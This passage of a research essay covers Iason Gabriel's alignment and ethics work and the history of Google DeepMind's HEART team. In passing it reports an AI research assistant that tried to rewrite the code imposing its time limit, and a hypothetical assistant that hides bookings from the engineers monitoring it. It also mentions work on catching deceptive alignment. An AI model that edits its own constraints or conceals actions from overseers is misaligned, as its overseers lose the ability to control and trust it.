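An assistant may also change what its user wants. The 2024 report defines an assistant as aligned with its user if it benefits them when they ask and in the way they expect. That test works only if the assistant has not shaped those expectations. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that alignment researchers usually treat human preferences as stable and independent of the AI system. They proposed "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how a system behaves within a relationship that changes its user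 over time.

In their account, an exchange with a machine feels like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, the other side is hard to replace, and past conversations influence later ones. Chatbots that forget everything between sessions mostly lack these features, but a system that remembers its user and manages part of their life could have all three.

A machine does not need feelings for users to become attached to it, and they may do so even when they know what it is. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him build it and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Kirk and colleagues cited a report from Character AI, a platform for AI companions, that it received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume.

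These figures show that many people use companions, but not whether companions change what people value. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that most research on how people respond to computers had used single sessions and that few studies had measured how AI systems alter preferences. Their argument is a good reason to run longer studies, but it does not yet establish how large the effect is.

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) made several of these arguments in *Nature* in August 2025. It returned to the boat-racing program from Gabriel's 2020 paper, which scored points without finishing the race, and added cases in which similar mistakes have practical consequences. In one, a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for comments, and it sends the document outside the firm's in-house team. Asking more questions would have prevented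 the breach, but an assistant that checks every detail is of little use. In another, an AI research assistant facing a time limit tried to rewrite the code that imposed it.

The comment proposed, as a starting point, that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user. This rule would not help the man at the clinic, since holding spare appointments may be legal. Gabriel and his co-authors recognised that the law is sometimes unclear or does not cover a case, and argued that agents also need to respect social norms and users' well-being. Relationships with agents should benefit users, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing. In a separate paper, which PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page lists as forthcoming, Keeling, Manzini and two colleagues argued that an agent's engagement should depend on the user behaving appropriately,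 and that the agent might discourage or withdraw from users who behave badly.

The *Nature* comment made three main recommendations to developers and governments. Developers should test agents in realistic conditions, including through randomised trials of their long-term effects on users. They should limit agents' permissions and release them in stages. Developers and policymakers should also support systems of many agents with technical standards, incident reporting and perhaps regulatory agents that monitor the others. The comment left open who would enforce these measures.

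*A Matter of Principle?* also left out bias, which had been central to DeepMind's early work on ethics and part of the first risk area in 2021. The 2024 report had still covered it. Gabriel and Keeling used unfair algorithms in policing, mortgage lending and welfare as examples of misalignment, and another chapter dealt with unequal access to assistants. In *A Matter of Principle?*, fairness is mainly a question of how to choose principles for everyone. This change of emphasis has a drawback, because people can agree on a fair principle and still build a system that works badly for a minority.

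### Objections to alignment with principles

Razeghi (2026) argued in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, so somebody or something has to interpret them. At the clinic, everyone might agree that patients should have fair access to care but disagree about whether holding a second appointment is fair. Razeghi added that many of these judgements appear only in a model's answers once people are using it. An auditor who checks a fixed set of answers may therefore miss them.

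Some evidence for this objection comes from the data that developers use to train models. Annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, often with a list of principles to guide them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studied two such datasets and found that annotators implicitly ranked the principles when these conflicted. The paper argued that current methods give annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny, and could create a false impression that a system meets ethical standards.

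Both papers criticise principle-based alignment in general, and no source consulted contains a direct reply from Gabriel or Keeling. In their 2024 chapter, they had already accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that developers often choose principles privately and that combining annotators' preferences can drown out minority views. In the short comment *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who is also a member of HEART, suggested that impartial deliberation could both identify principles for alignment and guide an AI system's own moral reasoning. This could help with hard cases, but it would move some discretion from annotators to the system, where it might be harder to see.

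In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov criticised crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human preferences, and having a model correct itself against written principles. They concluded that none of these methods gives morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Gabriel and Keeling could accept much of this, since they also thought that common approaches to alignment lacked the right justification. But the conclusion poses a practical problem for them, because developers would need another method to put fair principles into a model.

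*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk responding to Gabriel's 2020 paper, challenges it more directly. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength to argue for adding randomness to automated decisions. In a weighted lottery, the man with the suspicious mole would have a better chance of the appointment because his claim is stronger, but the woman with the rash would still have some chance. Gabriel could reply that people deliberating fairly would probably choose a rule that favours urgent cases. That seems likely at a clinic, where most people can see who needs help more. It is less certain in the cases for which Gabriel wanted a fair procedure, where people disagree about which needs are urgent.

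### Governing agents and disagreeing about consciousness

Gabriel's newest work deals with government and politics as much as with the design of AI systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued that regulators need to know more about a system than whether it counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh, the lead author, was at Carnegie Mellon University and had co-written the 2021 paper on language models. *Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, on 12 August 2026.

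Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed describing each agent along four dimensions:

- autonomy: how far it can act without outside direction
- efficacy: how much it can affect its environment
- goal complexity: how complicated the goals are that it can pursue
- generality: how many kinds of task it can handle

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale for autonomy from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full automation. At the lowest level of their version, a system can act only as the person in charge dictates. An agent's positions on the four dimensions make up its "agentic profile". The pair drew up profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with access to software tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars.

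凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Nature* version, illustrated the purpose with two systems that both count as agents. One can only place pieces on a simulated board, while the other can make payments and operate a computer. Applying the same rules to both would either burden the first needlessly or leave the second with too little oversight.

The profiles are more informative than the single level of risk that the European Union's AI Act uses to classify systems, but they are less useful for harms that arise from many agents together. An assistant that books appointments might have an unremarkable profile, and the clinic's problem would appear only when thousands of these assistants competed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognised that agents could collude or fail to coordinate, but each profile describes only one system. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*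 (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which shares two co-authors with the 2024 report, gives groups of agents more weight. It suggests that artificial general intelligence might arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model.

In a different line of work, Franklin contributed to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from several universities and AI companies. It argued that preventing harm is necessary but not enough, and that AI should actively help people to flourish. The 2024 report had left open whether assistants should do more than avoid harming their users' well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues recognised that a system with its own idea of a good life could become paternalistic, so they wanted users and communities to choose the goals. Their approach reduces this danger, but if Kirk and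 colleagues are right, a system that people live with for years may also influence what they choose.

The 2024 report had assumed that assistants had no moral standing of their own. Two years later, in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) considered what a society should do if its members cannot agree on whether some AI systems are conscious. People who form emotional bonds with an AI system may come to believe it is conscious, while others find the idea absurd. Bales and Gabriel asked how people could live together with this disagreement, without trying to settle who was right. Gabriel had asked a similar question in 2020, about how people with different moral beliefs could agree on principles for AI.

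Bales and Gabriel argued for continuing public deliberation, through which people might agree on policies while still disagreeing about consciousness. For example, one person might support a ban on abusing lifelike companions because the companions could suffer, and another because the habit could make people crueller to one another. Where people can't agree, a compromise might at least give each side something. They acknowledged that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and thought it would need mutual respect and what they called "democratic hope".

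This is a plausible way to keep the peace among people. But if some AI systems are conscious, a compromise reached without their input could satisfy every human participant and still treat those systems badly.

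## How HEART got its name and its place in Google DeepMind

### When the name appeared

Gabriel and his colleagues published their report on AI assistants in April 2024. The earliest known dated use of the name HEART came about six months later, in a Google DeepMind job advert titled *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*. The advert's deadline was 8 November 2024, so Google DeepMind had presumably chosen the name at least a few weeks earlier. No announcement of the team is known.

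The date when the older name fell out of use is less clear. DeepMind was recruiting for the Ethics Research Team in October 2021, when it posted *Ethics Research Intern* (2021). MINT's undated biography of Gabriel places him in the same team but calls his employer Google DeepMind, a name that dates from April 2023. If the biography was accurate when MINT posted it, the name HEART came into use between April 2023 and early November 2024. MINT also lists the ethics of advanced AI assistants among his subjects, which suggests a date in the later part of that range. But someone may have updated the employer's name without checking the team's, in which case the name HEART could date from as early as late 2021.

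HEART is most likely the direct successor to the Ethics Research Team, given Gabriel's role and the similar subject matter, but this is an inference. Gabriel is the only person the sources place in both teams, and the company could have split the older team or assembled HEART from several groups.

### The 2024 advert

Google DeepMind described HEART as part of "GDM responsibility research (R2)", which carried out interdisciplinary research and developed technologies for safe and beneficial AI. Google DeepMind did not name R2's head or other teams, so it is unclear how much of the company's ethics research took place there.

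HEART had three tasks: to anticipate and address the wider effects of advanced AI ahead of time, to align the technology with human values, and to guide its design and deployment. The first two fit work Gabriel had already published, the assistants report and his 2020 paper on alignment. The third depends much more on other people, because a philosopher cannot change how an agent works without the engineers who build it.

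HEART led work on agents, assistants and value alignment. Google DeepMind named policy, safety and foundational research teams as HEART's partners, but did not mention product teams. This suggests that HEART worked mainly with other researchers and advisers, and less closely with the people who release products, though the omission may mean little in a short summary.

The table compares this advert with *Ethics Research Scientist*, the older advert for the Ethics Research Team.

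| Point of comparison | Ethics Research Team (undated) | HEART (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Emerging ethical questions about AI | Ethics and effects of advanced AI, with current work on agents, assistants and value alignment |
| Place of value alignment | One of several optional research backgrounds | One of three named areas of work |
| Doctorate | Ethics, political philosophy, critical theory, the study of technology and its users, or something similar | Philosophy, social science, computer science, or a related field |
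| Technical knowledge | Some familiarity with AI, machine learning or data science | Knowledge of the technical AI landscape |
| Disadvantaged groups | A duty to study AI's effects on them | No such duty, though experience of including diverse communities' perspectives is an advantage |
| Research methods that count in an applicant's favour | Critical approaches, such as participatory and feminist methods | Qualitative and quantitative methods |
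| Work inside the company | Ethics training, case studies and support for reviews | Contributions to planning, development and evaluation |
| Work outside the company | Panels and conferences | Working groups, presentations and policy work |

Both jobs were for researchers who would publish. The clearest difference is in the subject matter. Value alignment had gone from a minor topic to a central one, and agents and assistants had been added. Gabriel's publications changed in the same way over the same years, so this difference probably reflects a real change in the work.

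Other differences are weaker evidence. The duty to study disadvantaged groups disappeared, but the team may still have done such research. Gabriel and his colleagues had included a chapter on unequal access in the assistants report only months earlier. The broader range of doctorates might mean that the team had become more technical, or only that it already had enough philosophers and needed other expertise. HEART was also not the only team to mix disciplines. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist Frontier Safety Governance* described another team with expertise in political science, ethics, philosophy, economics, hardware and national security.

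Each advert describes one vacancy, often in standard wording that several managers have edited. Comparing them can show what the company wanted from a recruit on two occasions, but not how the staff spent their time. Because the older advert is undated, the comparison also can't show whether the change was sudden or took several years.

### HEART and its neighbours after the merger

In April 2023, after the team took its first name and before it took its second, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Brain's researchers had built the image generator Imagen, used a large language model to help control robots, and contributed to speech technology for people with speech impairments. In its account of the two laboratories' work, Google DeepMind said the combined company aimed to produce both research breakthroughs and "transformative products". The merger gave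 DeepMind's ethics researchers many more colleagues whose work was meant to reach the public. It may also have prompted the team's change of name, but the only evidence for this is that the merger came first.

The company had another team with "alignment" in its name, the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety & Alignment Team. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) called it the company's main team for technical approaches to severe harms from AI. It had grown out of two earlier alignment teams, and DeepMind had employed a group working on AGI safety since 2016. Rohin Shah was one of its four leaders, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor.

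Half the team worked on AGI alignment. This included mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what happens inside a model, and amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people check AI systems' work. The other half developed and implemented the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. For 2025, Shah hoped to develop ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and catch deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

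The clinic example from the discussion of assistants shows how the work of Shah's team differs from HEART's. An assistant that holds three appointments for one woman raises a question for HEART, because it does what its user wants at the expense of other patients. If the assistant hid the extra bookings from engineers monitoring it, the problem would fall to Shah's team. The division roughly follows Gabriel's distinction between choosing the right values and building systems that reliably act on them.

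The two teams also recruited differently. HEART wanted a scientist with a doctorate and publications on AI, ethics and society. Shah planned to hire engineers first and did not require them to have doctorates. Scientists needed either a doctorate or comparable research skill. But the boundary between the teams was not strict. Google DeepMind listed safety teams among HEART's partners, and Gabriel had argued in 2020 that a system's technical design could limit which values it was able to hold.

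HEART's other important neighbour was Responsible Development & Innovation (ReDI). Google DeepMind advertised for an *AI Ethics & Safety Manager* to work with research and product teams on the "downstream impacts" of the company's research and its applications. It also advertised for an *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* to research risks such as persuasion, personalisation and agents, and to turn the findings into practical guidelines for developing and deploying models.

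These duties closely resemble those of the later Ethics & Society team, which advertised for a bioethicist. DeepMind had used similar wording when it asked that team to consider the "downstream implications" of its work. ReDI therefore looks like the successor to the team that advised on projects, while HEART continued the academic research. No source consulted confirms this succession, and the roles overlapped, since ReDI also carried out new research and HEART was meant to help with evaluation.

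### Who belongs to HEART

The sources name only two members, Gabriel and Matija Franklin. In his MATS biography, Franklin describes his work in almost the same words that Google DeepMind's 2024 job advert used for HEART's three tasks. His version ends with "the design and deployment of AI agents", while the advert referred to advanced AI systems in general. The similarity suggests that the team usually described itself by these three tasks, and that the list was not written just for one vacancy.

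Writing with Gabriel does not make someone a member of HEART. Geoff Keeling, for example, co-led the assistants report, but his website gives his employer as Google. Julia Haas, a philosopher who studies the nature of moral thinking, was a senior research scientist in the Ethics Research Team, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*. She may have moved to HEART, but the institute's page is undated and uses only the older team's name. HEART's size is also unknown.

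### New titles and new groups in 2025 and 2026

The older description of Gabriel's team remained in use for some time. The page for his Oxford seminar on 29 January 2025 introduces him as a senior staff research scientist and HEART's leader, but two months later Google Workspace called him a staff research scientist "in DeepMind's ethics team". Google Workspace had adapted its article from an existing podcast interview, so it may have kept an outdated description. Alternatively, the Oxford organisers may have updated their page after the seminar, or Google Workspace may have used "ethics team" as shorthand for readers who had never heard of HEART.

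The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI again named Gabriel as HEART's leader on the page for its 2026–27 colloquium, but his biography there is identical to the one on the 2025 seminar page. This shows that the organisers still thought the description suitable, but not that anyone had checked it.

In June 2026, Gabriel's profile on X gave his title as "AGI & Society Lead". The title could reflect a second role alongside HEART, a renaming of the team, or leadership of a larger group that includes it. If the Oxford biography is current, a renaming is the least likely of these, but the biography's age makes this a weak argument.

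The new title resembles the description of another line of work at the company, post-AGI research, which concerns what happens to society once AGI exists. Google DeepMind's job advert *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026), posted on 18 June, describes a role studying AGI's possible effects on political institutions, economics, law and human relationships, which includes running experiments and building ways to measure those effects. The advert does not mention HEART or Gabriel.

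Post-AGI research had moved closer to HEART's disciplines. In *Research Scientist Post AGI Research*, a job advert online by April 2025, Google DeepMind asked for a doctorate in computer science, mathematics, statistics or machine learning, or similar experience in industry. By December 2025, in *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, it was inviting applicants with doctorates in political science, sociology, philosophy, economics, law and psychology as well as computer science. The subjects overlapped too, as 404 Media reported in *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* that one such job covered machine consciousness, a topic Gabriel later took up with Bales. A larger group called AGI & Society could plausibly contain both HEART and post-AGI research, but this is a guess based on similar subjects and names.

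Google DeepMind hired two philosophers in 2026, Henry Shevlin and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, but no source consulted places either of them in HEART. HEART is an obvious possibility for Kasirzadeh, who had already written with Gabriel about language models and AI agents. Shevlin's work on machine consciousness would fit either HEART or post-AGI research.

In September 2026 the company also launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its consequences. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, said the institute's subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven economic growth. Legg wrote the introduction on the institute's website with James Manyika, a former Ethics & Society Fellow, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive.

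In other early essays, Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed 11 economic policies for a society disrupted by AI, and Stephen Cave wrote about what a practical utopianism could learn from the 20th century. None of these writers is a known member of HEART. The institute has taken up one task DeepMind had planned for Ethics & Society, helping society prepare for AI, but it appears to be a place to publish work from several groups and not a new home for HEART.

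### Whether HEART affects Google's models

Google DeepMind clearly wanted HEART to influence its technology. In a 2024 job description, it asked the new scientist to contribute to the company's planning, development and evaluation practices, and to look for ways the research could support other teams. The job description does not show that anyone carried out these duties, or that a model changed as a result.

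The evidence is better for AlphaFold's release. DeepMind's account of it, though written by the company itself, links specific advice from outside specialists to the decision to keep the low-confidence predictions. No source consulted offers anything comparable for HEART.

The public evidence is stronger for Shah's team than for HEART. Shah pointed out that Google as a whole, not only Google DeepMind, had published and updated the Frontier Safety Framework, which had required agreement from people across the company. Outsiders can compare Google's conduct with the framework, although it does not prove that Google's models are safe. HEART's known output is mainly research papers, which place no obligation on Google.

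The most direct claim of influence remains TIME's prediction, made five months after the assistants report came out, that the report would shape Google's AI systems and rules. TIME listed several of the report's recommendations: that companies avoid making agents too human-like, that agents always disclose that they are AI, and that developers decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's confirmation and which to prohibit.

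TIME also gave a reason for doubt. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned in a paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Google later made most of its money from advertising. This shows that publishing a warning does little to constrain a company when following it would be expensive, though it does not show that Google will ignore Gabriel.

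Finding the recommendations in Google's products would be weak evidence that the advice had influenced the company. If a Google assistant asks its user to confirm a payment, the designers may have read Gabriel's report, but they could equally have wanted to avoid refunds and lawsuits, or have copied a competitor. It would be stronger evidence if Google followed a recommendation that cost it money, such as limiting the use of personal data that people reveal to an assistant they trust. Even then, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned before it received the advice.

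In the interview that Google Workspace published in March 2025, Gabriel said developers still needed to build protections around assistants that people confide in, probably including some way for the assistant to push back. Google had by then introduced several products that could act on a user's behalf. The article mentioned these products alongside Gabriel's research but did not credit him or his team with any of their features.

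HEART may have had more effect than these sources show, because companies rarely publish internal advice. ReDI's staff, for example, worked directly with product teams and wrote guidelines on agents and persuasion, two subjects that Gabriel and his colleagues had studied at length. If ReDI's staff drew on the assistants report, its ideas could have reached Google's models without any public mention of HEART.
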